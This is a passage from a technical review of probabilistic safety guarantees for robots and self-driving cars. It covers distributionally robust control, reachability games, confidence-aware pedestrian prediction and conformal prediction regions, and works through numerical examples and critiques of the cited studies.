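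That test covered a single decision. On whole trips, the filter makes a new decision at every step, and the guarantee applies to each one separately. With a tolerated failure probability of 50%, only 12% of 25 trips were safe. Lowering it to 1% raised the share of safe trips to 96%, but the vehicle never reached its goal. With a tolerance of 10% and a larger radius, 96% of trips were safe and the vehicle reached the goal in 7.5 seconds on average. Four other methods were safe on between 4% and 28% of trips, although for two of them, trips on which the method found no solution were counted as unsafe.

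For a racing car on a simulated Barcelona circuit, they took the noise from the errors of their model on recorded laps. With r = 0.25 and L = 2, any simulated run that came within half a metre of the track's edge counted as a failure. The filter raised the share of half laps in which the car stayed on the track from 76% to 92%, while average speed fell only from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s. For an F-16 fighter jet flying low through a canyon, the filter raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88%.

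Each of these figures comes from 50 trials. The gains are large, but they don't confirm the full theorem, which requires a backup controller with a proved success rate. Neither the racing car nor the jet had one. In both cases the radius was also an input, with no proof that the true noise distribution lay within it.

### Where the radius comes from

Cherenson and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the radius, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter otherwise. Tuning it until the machine performs well in simulation may produce a good controller, but the theorem then no longer gives a guarantee for the real world.

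In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026) try to justify the radius by calculating it as the sum of one part for the machine and one for its surroundings. The machine's part comes from an adaptive controller rather than from samples, because the controller observes only a single state at any moment, not a distribution of states. It repeatedly compares the measured state with a prediction (a thousand times a second in the experiments), attributes the difference to an unknown force, and adjusts the machine's input to cancel that force. If the unknown forces act through the same channels as the controls and don't vary too abruptly, a theorem gives a fixed limit on the distance between the true distribution of states and the modelled one.

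The part for the surroundings does come from samples, and it shrinks slowly as samples are added. Suppose an obstacle stands in one of two places 1 m apart, each with probability one half. In 10,000 samples, the recorded share for one place is typically off by half a percentage point. Correcting this error moves 0.5% of the probability by 1 m, which gives an order-2 distance of √0.005 m, or 7 cm. With a million samples, the distance is still 2.2 cm. The paper's formula implies that 100 times as many samples reduce the distance by a factor of ten instead of about three, so it seems to be missing a square root.

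The planner must then keep the average squared clearance from obstacles in the worst 5% of simulated cases at or above r²/0.05. A radius r of 4 cm therefore requires a clearance of about 18 cm.

Hakobyan and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that followed four different paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs for each. Between 8% and 86% of runs failed without the adaptive part, while with it none failed on three paths and 1% failed on the fourth. This is strong evidence that the adaptive controller helps, but weaker evidence for the certified radius, because they started from the certified value and then tuned it for performance. The guarantee is also narrow, because it applies to each planning moment separately, holds only if the planner finds a solution, and assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot.

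An engineer may find it easier to justify ranges for familiar quantities. In *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025) let an adversary choose the mean and standard deviation of the noise at every step, within given limits. If the standard deviation of the shifts in the lane may be anything up to 1.5 cm instead of exactly 1 cm, the failure bound over 100 steps with B = y² rises from 2% to 3.25%. A meteorologist could check the corresponding claim that the wind is at most 50% more variable than in the recording.

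### Whether the samples are independent and relevant

The sample sizes above count independent disturbances. A car that records ten shifts a second collects 4,800 in eight minutes. But if the wind keeps roughly the same strength for a minute at a time, the recording contains only about eight independent wind strengths. With eight samples and one adjustable number, the failure bound at 95% confidence is 31%. Treating all 4,800 shifts as independent would give a bound well below 1%.

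Dependence between disturbances matters less when the machine is in use than when the samples are recorded. In the scenario version of Wu and colleagues' method, a new disturbance counts as a violation if it breaks the constraint in any state. The probability of at least one violation in k steps is therefore at most kε, even if one gust lasts for several steps. For ε = 0.01 and five steps, this bound is 5%, compared with 4.9% if the disturbances were independent. So engineers should spread their recordings over many days, even if this gives them fewer samples.

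The samples must also come from the conditions of use, and collecting more of them in the wrong place does not help. The 5,000 steps on the slippery ramp give no guarantee for a robot that moves on to wet grass. A Wasserstein radius helps only if someone can argue that the noise distribution on wet grass lies within that radius of the recorded one. One way to choose the radius is to record on several surfaces and measure how far apart the distributions are. This gives a reasonable radius for another surface of the same sort, but not for ice if none of the recordings included any.

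## Models of human movement and how they measure their own reliability

Engineers can often treat gusts of wind as draws from one distribution, but a pedestrian's next step depends on where that person is going and what is in the way. The most cautious model assumes that people might do anything physically possible, regardless of these factors. This gives strong guarantees but can rule out every path the robot could take. Other models predict where people are likely to move, and some also use observed behaviour to estimate how well those predictions fit.

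### Everywhere a person could be

A person's reachable set after time t contains every state they could reach by then through some sequence of possible actions. For someone who can walk in any direction at up to speed v, it is a disc of radius v·t. The crossing proof relied on this model with a maximum speed of 2 m/s, so a pedestrian's reachable set after the car's stopping time of 2.5 s is a disc of radius 5 m.

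A robot can't collide with a person if it always stays outside the disc that the person could have reached by then, as long as the assumed limit on the person's speed is right. But the disc keeps growing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, consider a small drone that shares a room 3.66 m square with someone walking at about 1 m/s. From the middle of the room, that person can reach every corner within 2.6 s. The drone's planned speed is at most 0.25 m/s in each direction, so it can move at most about 65 cm along the room before the disc covers the whole floor. No plan that lasts longer can avoid the disc. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives this as the original reason for predicting what people will do.

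### A game between the robot and the person

Avoiding the disc is also too cautious because it fixes the robot's plan before the person moves. Suppose the car is 100 m from the crossing and plans to drive over it in 10 s. A pedestrian could cover 20 m in that time, so avoiding the disc rules out the plan if anyone is within 20 m of the lane. The braking rule lets the car carry on until someone comes within 5 m, because the car can still stop then.

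Hamilton–Jacobi reachability takes such reactions into account by treating the encounter as a game. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the gap between the robot and the person. The robot tries to keep the margin positive, and an imaginary person tries to make it zero or less. If V(k, x) is the smallest margin that occurs within k steps when both play as well as possible, then V(0, x) = ℓ(x) and

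V(k+1, x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over robot actions [ min over human actions V(k, next state) ] }.

This resembles robust value iteration, except that the adversary picks the person's action instead of a probability distribution. For continuous motion, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs differential equation.

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which a hostile person could force a collision within the horizon. The robot can avoid one from any state outside the tube. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, use the tube as a safety monitor. The robot follows its ordinary planner until it reaches the tube's edge, when it switches to the action that maximises the worst-case margin.

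The tube can still be very large, because the calculation assumes that anyone might chase the drone, though few people do. If a drone moves away at 0.25 m/s from someone following it at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.75 m every second. With a horizon of 4 s, every position within 3 m of the person is therefore unsafe, even in open space.

Computing time is another obstacle because it grows quickly with the number of state variables. Methods that propagate a whole set of states forward in time scale better, but they slow down when the other agent's dynamics are uncertain. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) saves time by computing only how far another vehicle can move towards the robot. It finds the possible model of the vehicle that reaches furthest in that direction and computes the reachable set for that model alone.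 This took 0.15 s, compared with 0.46 s for the whole family of models. In the five directions listed in the paper, the result fell short of the full set by at most 4.8%. This error is small but on the unsafe side, so a planner would have to add a margin to keep the guarantee.

### The walking speed in industrial standards

In factories, a standard fixes the speed limit for people. ISO 13855, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), determines how far a light curtain or other sensor must be from the machine that it stops. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

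S = K·T + DDS + Z.

K is the speed at which people approach, which is 2 m/s for hands and arms and 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine stops. DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers any further allowances.

Suppose a machine stops within 0.5 s, DDS is 0.85 m and Z is 0.1 m. For someone walking, S is 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.1 = 1.75 m. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in the same half second, which is 0.7 m more than the formula allows for, so they could touch the machine while it is still moving.

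The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), excluded running, jumping and falling, and justified its speeds by long practical experience. This is reasonable in a factory, where the employer can forbid running, but a car maker cannot forbid pedestrians to run. Even the crossing proof's higher limit of 2 m/s did not cover a runner.

### People who usually pick the best action

Most people walk towards something, so a model that knows their possible destinations can rule out much of the disc, at least as unlikely. The noisily rational model assigns each action u in state x the probability

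P(u | x) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions u′. Q is the value of the action to the person, and β controls how strongly people prefer actions of higher value. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the model comes closer to predicting that people always take the best action.

For walking, Fisac and colleagues set Q to the negative of the sum of the step's length and the distance left to the destination after the step. Suppose someone's destination is 5 m straight ahead. A 1 m step forward has Q = −(1 + 4) = −5, a 1 m step to the side has Q = −6.1, and a 1 m step back has Q = −7. With β = 1, the step forward is three times as likely as the step to the side and 7.4 times as likely as the step back.

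Many researchers call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues suggest treating it as a measure of how well the model fits. For example, if a person walks around spilt coffee, the detour may look irrational under the model because the robot's map doesn't show the spill.

### Inferring the fit from behaviour

Confidence-aware prediction estimates β while the robot watches someone move. The robot starts with a probability for each of a few values of β. After each observed action, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule: it multiplies each one by the probability that the model with that value of β assigned to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

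Suppose a person must choose between two actions whose Q values differ by 1, and β is either 0.1 or 5. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the lower value of β, and then the person takes the worse action.

| β | Probability before | Chance of the worse action | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.0067 | 0.0060 | 0.11 |

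One poor action raises the probability of the low value from 0.1 to 0.89. The forecast widens because the predicted chance that the next action is also poor rises from 5% to 42%. It then takes seven good actions in a row to bring the probability of the low value back below 0.1, because a good action is only about twice as likely under the high value as under the low one, whereas a poor action is 71 times as likely under the low value.

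A long record of good behaviour can make the robot slow to change its estimate of β. After 100 good actions, or ten seconds at ten observations a second, it would take 16 poor ones in a row to raise the probability of the low value above one half. The method therefore assumes a small chance at each step that β has changed. In a version Bajcsy describes, when β changes, its new value is drawn from the starting probabilities. If the chance of a change is 2%, two poor actions raise the probability of the low value to 95%, however long the person behaved well before.

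The computer forecasts where the person will be by applying the model step by step for each value of β and averaging the results. The planner then rejects any flight path on which the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. It also uses a worst-case Hamilton–Jacobi calculation to surround the planned path with a box that contains the drone despite wind and other sources of tracking error.

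The calculation by Fisac and colleagues doesn't quite show that the resulting paths are collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, as they describe them. It approximates the collision probability for the whole path by the highest probability at any single moment. If the risk is 1% at each of 50 moments, the total could be anywhere between 1% and 50%. They acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that the drone can replan when the risk rises, but replanning helps only if a safe path still exists. The failure bound also depends on the human model being right, so it is weaker than the worst-case guarantee for the drone's own motion.

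### Tests with walking people

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. One version of the drone inferred β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a destination that the model included, all three versions kept similar distances. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the model, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster. They also flew a real drone around a walking person.

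These results suggest that inferring β can improve both safety and speed. But the test focused on exactly the type of error the method should handle, and 16 walks per setting are too few to check a collision probability of 1%.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) later made the inference faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They represent the forecast by 8,192 simulated people, whose movements a graphics processor computes in parallel. Forecasting one person's movement takes 8 ms. They report a speed-up of 300 times over a simple program on an ordinary processor, and the speed-up over a compiled program on the same processor is about 29 times.

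Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m. The robot averaged 0.7 m/s with one planner and reached 1.1 m/s with another. There were some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour. They don't report how many.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. The fix was to give fast movements a probability of almost zero for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This made the robot more useful, but the rule seems dangerous on a road, where someone standing at the kerb may suddenly run.

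*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) estimates the forecast's uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, without using β, and uses that uncertainty to constrain the robot's path. Nayak and Eskandarian tested the method offline on pedestrian paths in a narrow corridor that differed from the training data.

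### Leaving out only the least likely actions

Even if every step of a walk is fairly likely, the whole walk may be very unlikely. For example, ten steps that each have a probability of 0.2 have a joint probability of one in ten million. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, avoid this problem by using probabilities only to decide which actions to exclude. They allow

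{u : P(u | x, current belief) ≥ δ}

and compute the set of all states that a person can reach with these actions, without weighting them further. The robot's belief about the person's destination is part of the state. If an imagined person heads left for a while, the belief shifts to the left as well, and so do the actions allowed next.

The reachable set depends critically on δ. In the earlier model that drew a pedestrian's pace afresh in every step, running had a probability of 0.1% per step. The reachable set for δ = 0.001 includes running for a full two seconds, however unlikely that is under the model, but raising δ to 0.002 excludes running altogether.

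Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a model that included only two destinations, while the person walked straight ahead to a third, midway between them. An ordinary Bayesian forecast put too little probability on the space straight ahead, and the simulated robot collided with the person. The reachable set included this space, so the robot went around it. They confirmed this with a wheeled robot and a human participant. Their guarantee requires that every action with probability at least δ for the real person also has probability at least δ under the robot's current belief. The robot can't check this condition because the real person's probabilities are unknown.

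Excluding unlikely actions may barely shrink the region a robot has to avoid if the guarantee must cover nearly everything that people do. *Safety Methods for Robotic Systems* (Shih, 2021) divided the reachable set of a human-controlled vehicle into five regions, using data from people who steered the vehicle around a simulated robot. In one example, the vehicle had a 75.2% probability of being in the most likely region and a 77.5% probability of being in one of the four most likely regions. Reaching any higher probability required including all five regions, which make up the whole reachable set.

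### Drivers who respond to the robot

A driver on a roundabout may slow down to let a self-driving car in. A model in which people ignore the self-driving car can't predict this, so the car may wait for a gap it doesn't need. Tian and colleagues therefore model the human driver as either a leader, who chooses a path and expects the other car to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the other car. They treat the driver as noisily rational in both roles, and they estimated drivers' preferences about speed, comfort and safety from recorded driving.

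The robot infers the driver's role and β together. It discards paths with a probability of 0.001 or less, then takes the strongest acceleration, braking and steering on the remaining paths as the driver's limits in the Hamilton–Jacobi game. If the driver seems to be a follower, the limits are narrow and the tube is small. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls and the tube grows back towards its full size.

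Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters with each of three types of driver in each of two settings. The table shows how often the safety controller had to take over from the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
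| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With the adaptive tube, the safety controller took over much less often when the model was right and about as often as before when the model was wrong. None of the 20 encounters ended in a collision, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

Two further tests show that the method needs to infer both the driver's role and β. A version that inferred only the role collided with distracted drivers in 25% of encounters. A version that inferred only β, and treated drivers as unaware of the robot, was safe, but its override rate was 24.7 even with cooperative drivers, no better than with the full tube. Its model didn't account for drivers making room for the robot, so its confidence stayed low.

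Tian and colleagues also applied the tubes to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive tube classified fewer of them as unsafe than the full tube. But even a tube based on the limits of what each driver actually did next classified some ordinary driving as unsafe, because the game lets the other driver combine those limits in the most dangerous way at every moment, which real drivers don't do.

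### Behaviour missing from the model

A low β widens a forecast, but only within the actions the model includes. In Fisac and colleagues' model, people either stand still or walk at about 1 m/s, so no value of β gives any probability to someone running at 3 m/s.

The model may assign too little probability even to behaviour that it allows. With β = 0, a simulated person picks a new random direction at every step, so the steps largely cancel out. At 1 m/s and ten steps a second, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after 2.5 s is only 50 cm, and 99% of the forecast lies within about 1.1 m. A person who walks steadily in one direction covers 2.5 m. With half-second steps, the typical distance rises to 1.1 m. A robot with minimal confidence in its model may therefore still overestimate the probability that a person will stay nearby, particularly if its time steps are short.

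The shape of the distribution is also an assumption. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) found that a Gaussian model of highway driving might be valid for failure rates of 1% or more but was highly inaccurate for the much rarer events that matter most for safety. The noisily rational model reduces to this Gaussian model in the paper's setting.

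The NTSB found that, in the Tempe crash, the car's model of pedestrians did not include crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Inferring β might have helped, since a woman steadily crossing there would have fit the model poorly, which would have widened the forecast. But the wider forecast would have protected her only if it had widened in time and given enough probability to her walking all the way across the car's lane.

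### Recognising the error too late

In Tempe, the car was about 110 m away when it first detected the woman. It needed about 29 m to stop, so it could have waited four seconds before braking. But the software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, which would have reset an estimate of β based on that history to its starting value. By the time the software registered an emergency, the car was about 24 m away and could no longer stop in time.

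*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan et al., 2021) calculates the shortest and longest times in which a robot's belief about a person can reach a given level. It treats the belief as part of a dynamical system that the person's actions steer, and uses Hamilton–Jacobi methods to find these times.

In a simulated bookshop, the robot's model predicted that everyone would walk to the door, and the robot observed them every 0.45 s. Starting from even odds, it needed 0.9 to 2.7 s to become 90% sure that the model didn't explain someone's behaviour, even when the person's movements were as informative as possible. Recognition took longest in narrow corners, where people have to follow much the same path whatever their destination, and it took longer still if the robot started out confident in its model.

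In the same range of times, the car approaching the crossing at 10 m/s travels 9 to 27 m, and it needs 15 m to stop. More frequent observations would shorten the delay, though perhaps not in proportion. The update treats every observation as independent evidence, but ten observations of the same stride contain little more information than one.

The delay matters most when a robot stops guarding against one of the possibilities. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a robot car turning left across the path of another car that might either go straight or turn. They tested planners that started with the wrong belief about what the other car would do. One that committed to a single possibility after 0.33 s had an average minimum gap of −1.55 m, which means that the cars overlapped. Another first calculated the longest time that recognition could take and guarded against both possibilities until then.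 Its average gap was 0.54 m, and it ended closer to its goal than a planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout. However, the calculated time depends on a model, which assumes that the other driver wants to go either straight or left and never takes an action that is too unlikely under the model for that goal.

Starting with too much caution loses time but does not reduce safety. In a similar calculation, Bansal and colleagues started with a 90% probability that a person was moving at random, when the person was in fact walking straight ahead. The probability that the person was walking straight ahead took between 3.2 and 11.2 s to reach 90%.

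### People who adapt to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react to the robot. They argue that this assumption is plausible for small drones, and cautious when people get out of the way. But people may also step aside into the robot's new path, or stop when the robot's model predicts they will keep walking. Lu and colleagues noticed that people in their experiment often reacted to the robot, which made prediction harder. Tests that replay recorded walks or drives can't show this effect, because the recorded people never react to the robot being tested.

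Modelling the reaction creates a new risk. If a driver slows down, Tian and colleagues' robot becomes more confident that the driver is a follower, shrinks the tube and moves closer. But the driver may have slowed for another reason, such as looking for an exit, and then speed up again. By the time β falls, the robot may already be inside the full tube, where no action is sure to prevent a collision.

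The forecast and the plan also depend on each other. A robot that plans to pass on the left may make people step to the right, which makes the forecast behind the plan out of date. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, therefore alternate between forecasting and planning. They plan a path, simulate how people would react to it, measure the prediction errors for those reactions, and plan again with margins based on the errors.

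## Prediction regions with a guarantee, and people who react to the robot

Guarantees based on a model of human movement fail if the model is wrong about people. Conformal prediction removes this dependence by measuring how far the model's past predictions missed and using those errors to draw a region around each new prediction that contains the outcome with a chosen probability. A less accurate model gets larger regions, but the probability still holds. The method still requires new people to behave like the recorded ones, and they may not if they react to the robot.

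### Turning past errors into a radius

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the engineer trains a forecaster on one set of recordings and measures its errors on another:

1. Take N recorded trajectories that played no part in training the forecaster.
2. Forecast each trajectory and note its largest error, meaning the greatest distance between the forecast and the actual position at any time step.
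3. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the error with rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the radius q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. Draw a circle of radius q around each position in a new forecast.

The new person then stays inside the circles for the whole forecast with probability at least 1 − ε. With N = 99 and ε = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. With ε = 0.001, k would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so no finite radius gives the guarantee. The engineer needs at least 999 trajectories for this ε, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest recorded error.

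The guarantee requires the N recorded errors and the new one to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) defines this to mean that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. To prove the guarantee, suppose first that no two errors are equal. Since every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 errors. It is at most q exactly when it is among the k smallest, which has probability k/(N + 1). This is at least 1 − ε because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε). Ties can only raise the probability that the new error is at most q.

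Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors can be exchangeable without being independent. A hundred people who cross on the same rainy day share the weather, but if their order carries no information, the errors of any 99 give a valid radius for the remaining person. They don't give a valid radius for someone who crosses on a sunny day. The errors of robots on a shared mission depend on one another, so Cherenson and Panagou count each mission as one sample, however many robots take part. It makes sense to count people who cross in a crowd as one sample too.

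### Using the radius in a plan

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) adds the radius to the planner's safety margin. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian and the radius q is 0.8 m. The planner then keeps the car at least 1.8 m from every forecast position, so the car is never closer than 1 m to the pedestrian as long as the pedestrian stays within 0.8 m of the forecast. If no plan can keep the car 1.8 m away, there is no guarantee.

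Using the largest error along the whole path takes fewer trajectories than calculating a separate radius for each time step. With separate radii, the failure probabilities add up, as *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows. To keep the total failure probability to 5% over a path of 25 steps, each step would need ε = 0.002, which requires at least 499 trajectories instead of 19.

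Forecasts are less accurate further into the future, so a single radius large enough for the end of the path is too large for the beginning. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by a typical error for that time step before taking the largest. If the typical error is 10 cm after 0.5 s and 50 cm after 2.5 s, and the resulting threshold is 2, the radius grows from 20 cm to 1 m. The guarantee holds even if the engineer chooses the typical errors badly, as long as they don't come from the calibration data.

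### Coverage on average

The probability of 95% is an average over all the recordings the engineer might have made, so an unlucky recording may give less. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a known formula for the coverage from a single recording. With 99 trajectories and ε = 0.05, coverage is at least 91% with 95% confidence. With 999 trajectories, it is at least 93.8% with the same confidence.

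The guarantee is also an average over people and situations. Suppose 2% of pedestrians run, and the forecaster assumes that everyone walks. The circles might miss every runner and only 3.1% of the others. The overall miss rate would be 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 3.1%, or about 5%, so the guarantee would hold without protecting any of the runners. A planner may also take more risks near people because it has a certified radius, and the runners would bear most of that risk.

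An engineer can calculate a separate radius for each group. For ε = 0.05, the radius for runners requires at least 19 recorded runners, which means recording about 950 pedestrians if 2% of them run. The car must also identify a person's group when it makes the forecast, which is impossible for someone who starts running a second later. Alternatively, the engineer can group people by how unfamiliar their movements are to the forecaster. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) report that *SPARC*, a system that forecasts body movements, had 1.79 times its average error on the least familiar tenth of movements. These groups can make coverage more even, but no grouping guarantees 95% coverage for each person. Hossain and colleagues note that such strong guarantees remain difficult in general.

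### When a new plan changes people's behaviour

Suppose an engineer records pedestrians while the car brakes early at the crossing, and calculates a prediction region with a radius of 0.8 m. The planner had been using a larger margin, so with the new radius the car brakes later. Some people who used to step out now hesitate at the kerb, and the forecasts miss them by more than 0.8 m. A new recording gives a radius of 1.2 m, the car becomes more cautious, and people start stepping out again. Each recording describes how people reacted to the plan in use at the time, so its data aren't exchangeable with data from the next plan.

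Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep a guarantee in force while the plan changes. They assume a limit β on how strongly people react: if no action in the plan changes by more than Δ, nobody's path moves by more than β·Δ at any time. The forecast stays the same, so its error grows by at most β·Δ too, and a radius of q + β·Δ is large enough for the new plan. The method repeats four steps:

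1. Plan with a radius r. In the first round, r must be large enough to be safe without any data.
2. Carry out the plan many times and calculate q from the forecast errors.
3. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q + β·Δ, where Δ is the change from the old plan to the new one.
4. Make the new plan with r′ and return to step 2.

Step 3 is circular, because the new plan depends on r′. One solution is to search for the smallest r′ that works. Another is to assume that the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. If κ = β·L, it is enough that

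r′ = q + κ·|r′ − r|.

For κ below 1, the solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger.

Suppose the car starts with r = 2 m, the recorded errors give q = 0.8 m, and κ is 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 m. The 24 cm added to q allows for people's reactions to the change from 2 m to 1.04 m. If the next recording again gives 0.8 m, the radius falls to 0.85 m. If it gives 1.2 m, the radius rises to 1.25 m.

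The radius is guaranteed to converge if κ is below 1/3, a stable radius exists and the recordings are large enough. In the worst case, each round multiplies the distance from the stable radius by 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. This factor is 2/3 for κ = 0.25 but 3 for κ = 0.6. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on convergence, so each round has its own guarantee if the planner finds a plan. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' tests, each guarantee held with 95% confidence. The confidence that all 20 hold over 20 rounds could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

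### A simulated pedestrian and five drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close. They deliberately used a forecaster that did not account for this reaction. They targeted 90% coverage and used 1,000 runs in each round. To reach 95% confidence, the method used the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m while coverage stayed on target. Two methods that kept their first calibration used a radius of about 0.54 m, and the pedestrian almost always left the region at some point. When the method recalibrated every round without the extra allowance, coverage also fell to nearly zero at first, but it recovered once the radius settled. These results are good evidence that a pedestrian's reaction to the car can make old calibration data almost useless. They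 are weaker evidence about collisions, because this pedestrian leaves the region by moving away from the car.

In the second test, a drone flew among five others that reacted to it. Over five rounds, the radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m and the drone made better progress towards its goal, while coverage stayed above 90%. However, all the methods tested were safe in every run, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones being trained to avoid colliding with any drone. So the test doesn't show that the allowance was necessary for safety.

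It also used κ = 0.6, outside the range where the theorem ensures convergence. The radius may have settled anyway because it was shrinking, and the factor per round for a shrinking radius is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75.

The calculation for several drones seems to contain a mistake. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, so that the guarantee would cover all five at once. This ensures 90% coverage for each drone, but only 50% for all five together, because the five 10% failure probabilities may add up. Taking the largest error among the drones in each run, and then sorting the runs by that error, would avoid the problem.

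### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly without adding an allowance. After each round, they move the radius 80% or 90% of the way to its newly calculated value, which dampens swings, and they stop when the radius barely changes. Their guarantee applies only once the plan, people's behaviour and the radius no longer change one another.

Convergence again requires the feedback to be weak, meaning that the product of two constants must be below 1. One constant limits how much the radius changes when the distribution of paths shifts by a given Wasserstein distance, and the other limits how much the distribution shifts when the radius changes.

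They tested the method on simulated vehicles that plan around one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used conformal prediction, and its circles were allowed to miss up to 15% of the time. In the three-vehicle test, all three used it, and the limit was 10%.

| Method | Vehicles | Misses | Trips with a collision | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added margin | 2 | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
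| Calibrated once | 2 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated | 2 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 2 | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| No added margin | 3 | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 3 | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 3 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 3 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so an engineer can't assume that it will err on the safe side. Recalibration brought the miss rate much closer to the limit, but with three vehicles and no retraining the rate was still slightly too high. The test was also lenient, because it counted individual forecasts, while the guarantee covers every forecast of a trip. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds of the three-vehicle case without retraining, the regions, which had seemed to settle,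 started changing again.

The rounds before convergence have no guarantee. In the version with retraining, the vehicles begin by ignoring one another and often collide, which is acceptable only in a simulator. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the crowd navigation method of Huang and colleagues, which alternates between planning and forecasting, also gives a guarantee only after convergence. Their own method avoids unsafe early rounds, but it needs a safe starting radius and a valid β, and its guarantees fail if β is too small.

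### Adapting the radius during use

Adaptive conformal prediction updates the radius after every forecast and doesn't require exchangeable data. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to robots. In the form used by Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, the update is

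new q = q + γ·(m − ε),

where m is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 20 cm, each miss adds 19 cm to the radius and each success removes 1 cm. Other versions, including the one in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), adjust the permitted miss rate instead of the radius.

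Adding up the updates over K forecasts shows what the method guarantees:

share of misses − ε = (final q − initial q)/(γ·K).

If the radius stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side tends to zero as K grows. The long-run miss rate is therefore ε no matter how people behave, even if they react to the robot.

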